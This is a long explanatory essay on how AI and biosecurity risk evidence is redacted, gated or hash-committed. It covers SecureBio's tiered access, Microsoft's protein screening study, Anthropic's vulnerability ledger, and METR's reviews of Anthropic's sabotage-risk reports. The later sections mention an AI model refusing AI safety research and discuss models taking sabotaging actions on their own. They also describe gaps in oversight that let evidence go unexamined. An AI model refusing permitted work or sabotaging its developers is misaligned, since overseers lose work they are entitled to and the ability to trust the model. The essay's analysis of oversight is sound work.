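Hardly any of this is hazardous, since the number of questions, the graders' qualifications and the average human score would not help someone make a weapon. A company can also safely say how it will interpret the scores. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the company announces its rule in advance, which lets readers hold the company to it. A score under 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score will count only as weak evidence that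 the model has them, because the questions are easier than real laboratory work.

The example question is the item most likely to be dangerous, and STREAM lets the company black out large parts of it. To show how, McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample that hides the organism, the change the question asks about and every step of the answer. The sample still shows the instructions to the model, the number of steps removed and their approximate length in words, along with a note that the question is slightly harder than average for the test. Readers can see that the model had to produce a long, specific procedure, but they don't get the details needed to carry it out.

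The words left around a redaction can help a reader work out the missing ones. Suppose a blacked-out name could refer to any of 50 organisms. If the rest of the question rules out four fifths of them, ten are left, and another clue of the same strength leaves two. A reviewer who knows the field should therefore try to fill in the gaps before publication. Someone who already knows the missing words is a poor judge of whether others could guess them, because the remaining text will seem more revealing than it is.

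If a company has to withhold something that STREAM asks for, it should give the information to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and confirm in the report that it has done so. The independent party then contributes what McCaslin and colleagues call an attestation, a statement about the missing information. A company that does this loses no points, and it can use the same procedure for hazards that the standard did not anticipate. Several developers already share many details of their tests with such organizations, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist.

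An attestation is more useful if it answers a definite question. "We have seen the questions" gives a reader very little, whereas "we read all 48 questions, and the published example is typical" supports a specific claim. STREAM also says that companies should not have to reveal proprietary methods. This is reasonable, but it brings back the old difficulty that outsiders can't tell a public danger from a trade secret. Companies could reduce the problem by stating which of the two applies to each omission. (Redacted company risk reports raise the same problem on a larger scale.)

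STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a company could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. They expect outside experts to find a test's flaws once its description is public.

### Can readers check the results?

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Ho and Berg argue that benchmarks were the only tests of biological risk then in use whose reported results people could clearly interpret. Benchmarks usually come with example questions that readers can analyze. Ho and Berg argue that companies published too little about the other tests for anyone to work out what a given level of performance meant.

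McCaslin and colleagues give two examples of the problem. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models described a controlled trial of whether AI helps people plan to acquire biological weapons, but such a trial is worth much less if outsiders can't examine its method. For its report on o3, OpenAI made a public multiple-choice test open-ended. The change was sensible, but it makes the new scores hard to compare with other people's unless OpenAI documents it well. McCaslin and colleagues also note that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. AI companies have a similar interest in finding their products safe. Groups that campaign about AI risk have the opposite interest, so readers have just as much reason to check their results.

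The virology test and the trial with novices are strong evidence that a dangerous subject, the usual excuse for these gaps, is not a good general excuse. Both teams published their designs, human baselines and scores on a sensitive subject. Publishing the design can also explain results that seem to conflict. In February 2026, the month the trial's results came out, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI helped novices do much better than people with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. Its tasks were done on a computer, while the trial's participants had to handle cells and liquids. A reader who saw only the two conclusions would have thought one team must be wrong.

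Readers can sometimes find the weakest part of an argument without seeing the withheld details. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published when the virology test came out, printed one sample question and concluded that public AI models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". Its argument was that a few hundred top virologists had the relevant skills before, and that hundreds of millions of people could now get them from a chatbot. This assumes that good advice gives a beginner an expert's skills, and readers can spot that gap without the hidden questions. The trial with novices later tested something close to that assumption and found at most a modest effect.

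Outsiders can't tell from published designs and scores whether the official answers are correct. Virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, which is surprisingly low. SecureBio thinks that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying what experts collectively believe, and that AI models are good at it because they have learned from so many experts' writing. Another possibility is that some of the official answers may be wrong. SecureBio's reviewers made this less likely by checking each other's questions, but SecureBio also noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key. An average score or one sample question can't settle these cases, so someone independent has to read the disputed questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get access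 to the full set.

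## Giving the full version only to vetted readers

SecureBio uses tiered access for its virology test, publishing a description but giving the full set of questions only to approved readers. Unlike simply leaving details out, this lets approved outsiders repeat the work and build on it, but somebody has to decide who gets access for as long as the material stays dangerous.

### Six steps and their weak points

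The author first splits the work into an open part and a restricted part. For each piece, the author compares what a malicious reader could do with it to what that reader could already do with public material. The split fails if readers can rebuild the restricted part from the open one, or if the open part no longer supports its own conclusions. Several restricted levels are better than one, because someone who needs only a table of results then doesn't also receive the software.

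A custodian stores the restricted part and answers requests. Authors are a poor choice for this role because they change jobs and may not want to help a rival or a critic. An outside custodian needs steady funding and a successor in case it closes. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a summary of two recent proposals for biology, notes that developers of biological AI tools have few resources for managing access.

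The custodian needs criteria for applicants and a way to verify what they say. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes stricter checks for riskier tools. Names and employers are fairly easy to verify, but intentions are not. Suppose 1,000 people apply and one is malicious. A committee that wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants and catches the malicious one 90% of the time will turn away about 50 honest people and still have a 10% chance of giving the material to the malicious one. Refusing that many honest people for that level of protection may be justified for a very dangerous document but not for a mildly worrying one.

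Approved readers sign an agreement not to pass the material on. A custodian can enforce this more easily against a university than against a person in another country, but penalties can't retrieve a file once it has leaked. If each of 100 approved readers is 99% likely to keep the material secret, and they leak independently, the chance that none of them will leak it is only 37%, by the same arithmetic that Conjecture applied to its staff. A custodian can lower the risk by letting readers work on the custodian's computers instead of taking copies.

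Finally, the custodian should set a date or an event that ends the restriction. The other proposal, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a policy article in *Science*, would restrict only a narrow set of data about pathogens and have governments regularly reassess the restrictions. Without a scheduled review, custodians have little reason to release anything, because people will blame them for a misuse but hardly notice a delay.

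### Two bird flu papers without a custodian

An attempt at tiered access in 2011 failed because nobody had built a way to run it. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier had submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka had submitted his to Nature. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) considered both papers over five and a half weeks, through hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On November 21, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with people who needed them, because it feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses.

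Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle, on condition that the US government created a way to get the full papers to researchers and health officials. Experts at an international meeting in February 2012 concluded that this was impractical. Health authorities in many countries watch for dangerous changes in bird flu, and a list that included all of them might have been too long for the details to stay secret.

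The board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts, and this time it recommended publishing both. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, which it wanted revised first (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). To explain the change, the NSABB (2012) cited new evidence that knowing specific mutations might improve international surveillance. It also argued that countries can only cooperate against pandemics if they share information freely.

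Outsiders could not fully check these reasons, because the decision to publish in full was based partly on a private briefing, some of which remained private. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, said the board had also considered unpublished data on the spread of disease and relevant security information. Kawaoka said the data he and Fouchier had presented in February clarified the threat, but he cited confidentiality and would not give details. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that the board asked for some additional information it had heard from Fouchier to be left out of the paper.

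Even after the board's approval, the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending the revised manuscript to Science (CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*). He later received permission, and both papers appeared in full that year. Any access system for international research has the same problem, because a custodian in one country may approve a reader even though another country's law forbids the authors from sharing the full version with that reader.

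### A toxin sequence waiting for a treatment

The NSABB had stressed an urgent need for better ways to communicate such research, but the journal had to improvise again with the new botulinum toxin in 2013. The sequence was withheld because no treatment was known. This gave the restriction a clear ending condition, which the bird flu plan had lacked, but the secrecy also made it harder to do the research needed to find a treatment.

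Other laboratories' tests of the existing antitoxin removed the reason for secrecy, and the sequence is now public. A custodian could have arranged those tests at the start by sending samples to laboratories already equipped to handle botulinum toxin. The case therefore supports restricted sharing over withholding, even though the first report overstated the danger. If the toxin had been as resistant as its discoverers thought, outside laboratories would have needed the material even more.

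### Microsoft's protein study

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann faced a similar decision in 2023. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous requests. While preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Horvitz and Wittmann found that AI tools for designing proteins could alter known toxins so that this software often missed them.

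The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that a White House biosecurity official came to the workshop that October with the team's paper and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. The team treated the weakness like a software bug and kept it secret until a fix was in use. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers. In July 2024 the team told the members of an international consortium of DNA companies about the weakness and the fix at the same time. The team released a preliminary paper in December 2024 and published the final one in *Science* in October 2025.

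Nearly two years passed between the discovery and the Science paper, but most of the people who had to act knew within the first year. This early warning is the main advantage of restricted sharing over silence. It worked partly because the defenders were few and organized, with more than 40 companies and institutions in one consortium. The fix may not last. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that helped with the study, wanted someone to repeat it every six months because the AI tools tested were already two years old.

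Some experts in governments and biosecurity organizations urged the team to publish with full openness, while others urged restraint. The team submitted a version that left out sensitive details and explained why. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz says that the journal's reviewers then asked for some of those details. The team proposed a permanent gatekeeper, and Science agreed. For this role, the team chose the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that works on safeguards for biotechnology.

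IBBIS holds the restricted material in three tiers of rising concern: the altered sequences, the same sequences with their screening results, and the software. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said on the podcast that the rules start from what should disqualify a person, not from what qualifies one. Most people with a recognizable institution and a reason for their request should get access, and someone without an institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons and a chance to reply.

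The system also provides funding and a way to end the restrictions, the two most obvious gaps in the bird flu plan. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program in perpetuity. The terms allow IBBIS to release material when the risk subsides, and set out how another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

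Tiered access may have made the published paper more open. Alexanian pointed out that the Science version contains a lot of information that the preliminary paper had left out. The team had considered whether publishing each piece of data would change the risk, given what people could already do with public tools, and judged that much of it would not. Some scientists had told her that they found even the preliminary paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it included data. But by October 2025 the fix had been available for more than a year, so the team might have released more even without tiered access.

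It is unknown whether the gatekeeping works. Alexanian called it a pilot and hoped that a number of people would get access, or say why they had failed. More than a year after the paper appeared, neither Microsoft nor IBBIS seems to have published how many people applied, how many got in or how long they waited. Publishing these figures would reveal nothing dangerous. If almost nobody has applied, the restricted tiers have done little for science, and if IBBIS has refused almost nobody, the review may offer little protection.

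Developers can also apply tiered access to a working system. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and other makers of important software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called this "in many respects" the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged, but had a reservation about what the public had been given. A developer can keep monitoring how approved people use a system, which isn't possible with a document once they have read it. NTI's proposal for biological tools also relies on this ability to monitor use.

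### Proving that a hidden document exists

People without access have to trust that the restricted material exists, but a hash commitment reduces the trust they need. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work out the document from the code or find two documents with the same code.

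Suppose Mia learns which day a company will recall a faulty heater, and wants to be able to prove later that she knew. She uses a toy hash function that replaces each letter with its place in the alphabet (A is 1, B is 2 and so on). For each letter from left to right, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the letter's number and keeps the last three digits. "TUESDAY" gives 325, which Mia publishes. After the recall she reveals the word, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the recall happened on Thursday, she can't claim she had written down that day, because "THURSDAY" gives 146.

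This toy version has two defects. First, there are only seven days in a week, so a curious reader can calculate all seven codes and see which one matches. Mia can prevent this by adding a long random string to the word before calculating the code, and revealing the string along with the word. Second, there are only 1,000 possible codes, so Mia could easily find another text that gives 325. Real hash functions have far more possible codes. One version of SHA-3, a widely used standard, has about 10^67.

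Mia's code proves that her text existed when the code became public and that she has not changed it since. Readers can trust the date only if they trust the record of it, so someone else, such as a web archive, should keep a copy. The code does not show that she knew anything. She may have guessed, or she may have published seven codes in seven places, one for each day, and revealed only the right one. Readers can rule this out only if she lists all her codes in one place beforehand and promises to reveal every text, including the wrong ones.

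### Anthropic's sealed software flaws

In April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found in other people's software were still unpatched. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described several of these flaws only in general terms and admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They therefore published hashes of 15 files, each a report of a flaw or a working attack, and promised to reveal each file within 135 days of telling the people responsible for the software. They acknowledged in a footnote that the files "could be empty", since the hashes prove nothing about their contents.

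In May Anthropic turned this into a public ledger. Each entry starts as a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has told the software's maintainers about the flaw, the entry also shows how serious it is. When the period for fixing the flaw ends, Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of flaw, and normally a link to the original document. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how readers can calculate the document's hash and check it against the one in the ledger. The document includes the severity rating given when it was sealed, so Anthropic can't quietly replace an exaggerated rating with a lower one.

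Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects when the ledger opened. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and the ledger held 7,349 hashes (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12%.

The ledger gives outsiders limited evidence about dates and withdrawals. Anthropic warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it, so an outsider who wants proof of a date needs an old copy of the page. Anthropic never removes a hash, but if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the hash, the date and a mark showing the withdrawal. They can count these entries but can't check why Anthropic withdrew the findings.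 Many withdrawals are probably innocent, since even an edit to the details creates a new hash and a new entry.

The evidence that the flaws are real comes from people checking them rather than from the hashes. Six outside security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this review, and says these may include false alarms. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

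Someone also has to check that promised disclosures happen on time. About three weeks after the ledger opened, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found ten flaws that were past Anthropic's 90-day mark and still hidden, with 168 more due within a month (Garrity, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He also complained that it was hard to tell when a deadline had passed. Anthropic's policy mentions 90 days, a further 45 days after a patch, extensions of 14 days and broader exceptions. By November Anthropic had revealed many more findings, so it had not abandoned the ledger, but the headline figures do not include how many it revealed late. A single "reveal by" date beside each hash would let anyone check whether a disclosure was late.

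### Benchmarks with hidden answers

Anthropic's hashes are meant to be temporary, but *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a use for hashes in which the hashed text never has to be revealed. A bioterrorism benchmark with published answers would amount to a manual, but if its makers keep the answers private, developers have to trust them to grade the models. In a hashmark, the questions are public and each correct answer appears only as a hash. Developers put the questions to a model, hash its answers and count the matches.

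Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts hash their answers to those too, skipping any they are unsure of. The auditor drops questions that too few experts answered or on which the hashes differ, and publishes the rest. The auditor never sees an answer in plain text, which protects the answers but makes the questions harder to repair. If one chemist writes "sulfur" and another writes "sulphur", their hashes differ and the auditor may drop a good question.

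Guessing is the main threat, as it was for Mia. Anyone can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question in two tries, so the answers have to be obscure as well as unambiguous. Bricman also recommends a slow hash function, which takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying a list of 10,000 chemical names would then take a week. But a person with 100 rented cores could finish in under two hours, and an AI model could put the likeliest names first. If the right name is among the model's top 100 guesses, those same cores would find it in about a minute. The match would also confirm that the guess was right, and that confirmation may be more useful to a malicious person than the guess itself.

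Bricman acknowledges this and aims only to make such attacks harder than other ways of learning the same thing. Releasing only the total number of correct answers would not solve the problem, because an attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the total changed. The public questions also create Bostrom's attention hazard, because they show what experts consider worth knowing.

No widely used benchmark of dangerous knowledge seems to have adopted the method, perhaps partly because it requires short, exact answers. That requirement suits questions about the name of a chemical much better than the practical laboratory problems in SecureBio's test, where a good answer may take a paragraph and two experts would rarely word it the same way.

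## Redacted company risk reports and how outsiders check the redactions

AI companies now publish long reports on whether their models could help cause a catastrophe. Some of the evidence would interest rivals because it concerns how a company trains its models, and some could help people misuse the models, so companies may redact it. A hash can prove that a redacted passage exists and that nobody has altered it, but only someone who has read the passage can judge whether it would have changed readers' minds. In October 2025 Anthropic tried out a procedure in which the company marks what it has removed, and an outside evaluator reads both versions and says publicly whether the removals are reasonable.

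### How the pilot worked

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report for a model this weak, so the company could practice with little at stake.

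Anthropic wrote the unredacted report, then prepared a version with proposed redactions and replacement wording. In August it gave both versions to a small team at METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel but at first could not discuss the material with the rest of METR.

The public version opens with a redaction statement, in which Anthropic (2025) says it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic also says it made the full text available to METR, to an internal team that stress-tests the company's safety arguments, and to its technical employees more broadly. It asked METR and the internal team to comment on the redactions.

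Readers can see where each removal occurs. In an appendix, for example, Anthropic says that the private version has more detail on how Opus 4 differs from its predecessor, including a rough estimate of how much more computation went into it. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every removal. Without that confirmation, readers could not rule out that Anthropic had also cut unfavorable text without marking it.

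Letting technical employees read the full text takes little effort and adds a check on the redactions. An engineer can object if they know that a passage labeled "commercially sensitive" was redacted because it is embarrassing. METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the report or the documents behind it, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of broken safety commitments related to sabotage.

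### METR's four criteria

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out at the same time as the report. Anthropic had asked METR to judge the report's redactions by four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | METR's answer for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Fairly little: technical details of how it filters training data, trains models and changes them between generations, and the status of internal research |
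| Justification | Does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public? | Yes, all the removed text fell under the two stated grounds |
| Balance | Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency? | Yes, publishing the text would have done little for transparency or safety, or even made things worse |
| Materiality | Do any redactions matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | Two pieces of information mattered to its assessment |

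Both material items concerned differences between models. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was similar enough to earlier models that experience with them was a useful guide, and that its conclusions about Opus 4 also applied to a later version, Opus 4.1. A reader can't judge either argument without some idea of how large the differences were. Experience with an old model may still be a good guide if the new one took three times as much computation to train, but the argument is far weaker if it took 100 times as much.

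METR recommended that Anthropic summarize this information for readers. In the final version of the report, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" (the amount of computation, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. METR thought the estimate and the details themselves should be left out.

This summary describes the kind of evidence that exists but reveals little of its content. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic listed conditions under which its conclusions would no longer cover a future model, including an improvement over the previous model equivalent to a fivefold increase in computation. Anthropic could have replaced the summary with a bound, by saying whether Opus 4's own improvement was above or below that threshold. Readers would then have known whether Opus 4 passed the company's own test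 for gradual progress, and rivals would have learned little.

METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, but it could confirm that Anthropic had produced a figure and that the figure, if correct, supported the argument. Reviewers who read a redacted passage can report what it says, but they need other evidence to know whether it is true.

The materiality criterion is too narrow because it covers only redactions that bear on METR's disagreements. Readers have just as much need to know if a redacted passage was the main reason METR agreed with a claim. In practice, METR did not limit itself to disagreements, and both items it identified helped explain why it agreed with Anthropic. A company that copies these criteria should ask reviewers which redactions affected any of their conclusions.

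### What changed during the pilot review

An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published review has 9 minor and 3 significant. METR calls an issue significant if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain without overturning the report's main conclusion. Some of the 12 published issues were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than 11 of the original 23. METR published only the final list, so readers can't see which issues it dropped or whether Anthropic answered them well.

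In one public correction, Anthropic revised parts of its report after METR asked for details about a side effect of its training methods. Anthropic had first described the effect as negligible, but investigated further and found that it might not have been. It attributed the mistake to internal miscommunication that became clear only because of METR's questions. This is good evidence that outside review can improve a report. However, METR found the problem by asking questions, and comparing the redacted and unredacted versions of the report might never have revealed it.

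METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that METR knew of every innovation that would substantially affect the model's dangerous abilities. METR published the questions but was not allowed to publish Anthropic's answers. It had used a similar checklist in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which includes a public summary. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve that evaluation before METR could publish it.

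To test those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, but misleading a reviewer is riskier for a company when the reviewer can speak to its staff alone.

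Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing.

### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

The second report of this kind, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, came out in early 2026. By then Anthropic had committed to writing one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. The report has nearly the same redaction statement as the pilot, but each of its five redactions also has a footnote. Anthropic labeled four of them "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons".

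METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found these labels broadly fair, with two corrections. One of the four passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR would have labeled the fifth "public safety and operational security reasons", because publishing it would also have exposed how the company protects itself.

METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, except for part of one passage, which Anthropic could have published with little downside. A finding this specific is more useful than a verdict on the redactions as a whole, because a company can respond by redacting a few words instead of a paragraph. METR did not identify the passage, so outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic followed the advice.

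The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions. METR marked the places in its review where redacted text or private messages informed its opinion, so readers can see which judgments they have to take on trust.

METR also dealt with a weakness of the pilot by publishing two reviews, one of the report as METR received it on February 11 and one of a revised version from March 3. The second review lists two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones, and an appendix lists everything METR dropped. METR (2026) recommends the first review because it shows the report as originally received. This is sensible because a company can fix every problem a reviewer finds and may still have others that the reviewer missed, so the first draft is better evidence of how reliable the company's own work is.

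### Separating public danger from business interest

Readers can't tell from a plain "[redacted]" whether the missing passage would help someone misuse a model or help a rival company. Removing misuse information protects the public, but removing commercially useful information protects the company and leaves the public less informed.

In the pilot, the sentence about the missing compute estimate does not specify which of the two grounds applied. Often both could apply, as with a training trick, and the company has an incentive to cite the more public-spirited one.

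Labeling each redaction makes this harder, because a reviewer who has read the passage can dispute the label. Labels also let readers apply a different standard to each kind of gap. It is reasonable to ask a company to accept some commercial disadvantage and publish a summary or a bound when a commercial secret is material to a safety claim, but when a dangerous detail is material, it may be better to leave it out and rely on a vetted reader. Readers can also count how many redactions were made for each reason. Four of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report protected the business, which readers could not have learned from a single statement giving both reasons for the whole report.

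METR's corrections suggest that labels should allow more than one reason. Labels could also state how much text is missing and what it supported. A company might write, "We removed about 40 words for commercial reasons. They give a figure that supports the previous sentence, and the reviewer has read them." This would reveal no more about the figure than the pilot's summary did, and readers would know which claim depends on the missing words.

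Labels can leak information too. An intruder who sees a passage labeled "operational security" learns roughly where the company describes its defenses. The risk seems small with a label this broad, but it is a reason to avoid narrower ones.

### Evidence that was never in the report

METR checked the five marked passages. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions, and much of the information in those answers appears in neither version of Anthropic's report. METR did not review whether any of that information should have been public.

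Some of these answers changed METR's findings. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR objected that readers could learn little from the improvement without knowing its cause. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers of the review know that an explanation exists and that it satisfied METR, but not what it is. For them, the effect is the same as a redaction, except that Anthropic's report doesn't mark the omission, and they are given no reason for the secrecy or judgment on whether it was justified.

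METR made other answers public. Anthropic wrote in its report that an automated check of its training tasks had failed to run on a "small minority" of them. METR wrote in its review that the figure was 4% and that staff had done a basic review of those tasks by hand. Anthropic also told METR that one set of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR published this and said it was now slightly more inclined to suspect uncaught errors in the other experiments.

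METR did have to be careful about what it revealed. It reworded one minor issue so as to give away less about how Anthropic had scaled up and trained the model, and disclosed that it had done so. During this trial period Anthropic could also veto the whole review, a power METR wants to limit to redactions in future. (Assessors working inside companies face similar terms.)

A report can rely on private evidence even when it contains no redactions for a reviewer to assess. In spring 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covers whether AI could soon automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions. The section still relied heavily on private evidence, especially a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements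 to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

Anthropic wrote in the report that none of the 16 people believed the model met this threshold. Five of them had first given other answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic could accurately have written that 15 people thought the model probably fell short and one had not answered. METR (2026) classed this as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the text. Checking the redactions would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in a summary.

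METR agreed with the section's conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in the report was not enough to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. Outside reviewers with their own evidence depend much less on what the company chooses to share.

Anthropic also removed an entire appendix from the same February report, including its title, so the contents list shows only "[Appendix redacted]". METR was reviewing a different part of the report and gave no opinion in its review on whether the appendix needed to be removed. A reviewer's assignment therefore matters as much as the criteria, because if a company asks for comments on one section, redactions elsewhere may go unexamined.

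### The August 2026 report

By the summer, Anthropic had added more of this procedure to its Responsible Scaling Policy. A version from April lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request an outside review of any risk report and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The version that took effect on July 8 has separate sections on redactions and external review. According to an article carried by Webull, the updated policy requires the company to disclose any redactions in public risk reports and allows it to split up reviews of the unredacted text. Splitting a review would limit how much any one outsider could leak. But if each reviewer saw only part of a report, outsiders might not notice that a passage removed from one chapter undermines a claim in another.

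Anthropic published its next report on August 14. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one incident that the company redacted in full. The Trust had not asked for an outside review, but Anthropic published a review by its own model. The company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

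Claude first noted its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the section it reviewed candid on the whole, but judged the redacted incident among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended. It argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair and said that two of them, neither about the redaction, would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

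Claude's review gave readers a specific complaint about a specific redaction, which is more than most redacted documents offer. Claude could also search internal messages for things the draft had left out, whereas METR had mostly relied on asking. But Anthropic trained Claude, chose what it could see and decided to publish the result. An outside evaluator who had read about the same incident could have told readers whether Claude's complaint was justified. A short paragraph could have described the incident in abstract terms, giving the type of behavior, its severity, how staff noticed it and whether they had fixed the cause.

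The report also shows the limits of checking redactions. Anthropic disclosed a gap, since closed, in its safeguards against biological misuse. The gap was open when the company published its February report, but the people writing that report had not considered that part of the company's operations, so it contained nothing about the gap to redact. Anthropic has now raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

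In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was glad that Anthropic had volunteered so much alarming information. He was moderately reassured, assuming the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". He thought the Trust should at least request an outside review next time. Such a review could make that assumption safer if the reviewers are allowed to see more than the draft they receive.

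### What the law allows companies to remove

Anthropic chose its procedure voluntarily, but company safety policies have since become a basis for legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as examples. All three let companies withhold sensitive material from the public, and they differ mainly in who else can read it.

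SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. It also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. These descriptions are similar to Anthropic's labels. The company must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law does not require an outsider to compare it with the published version, so a mistaken description could go uncorrected until someone has cause to demand the original.

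New York's legislature passed a stricter rule on access in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. That version let developers redact their published safety protocols to protect public safety, trade secrets or privacy, among other reasons. The state's attorney general and homeland security division could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

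The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give their full safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Where publication is needed to deal with serious risks, they also publish summaries, from which they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The code does not require them to label each removal in the public version. The AI Office can see what was removed, but the public learns its opinion of the redactions only if the office decides to comment. In the pilot, by contrast, METR's task was to give its opinion publicly.

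## Outside assessors who publish under a company's redaction rights

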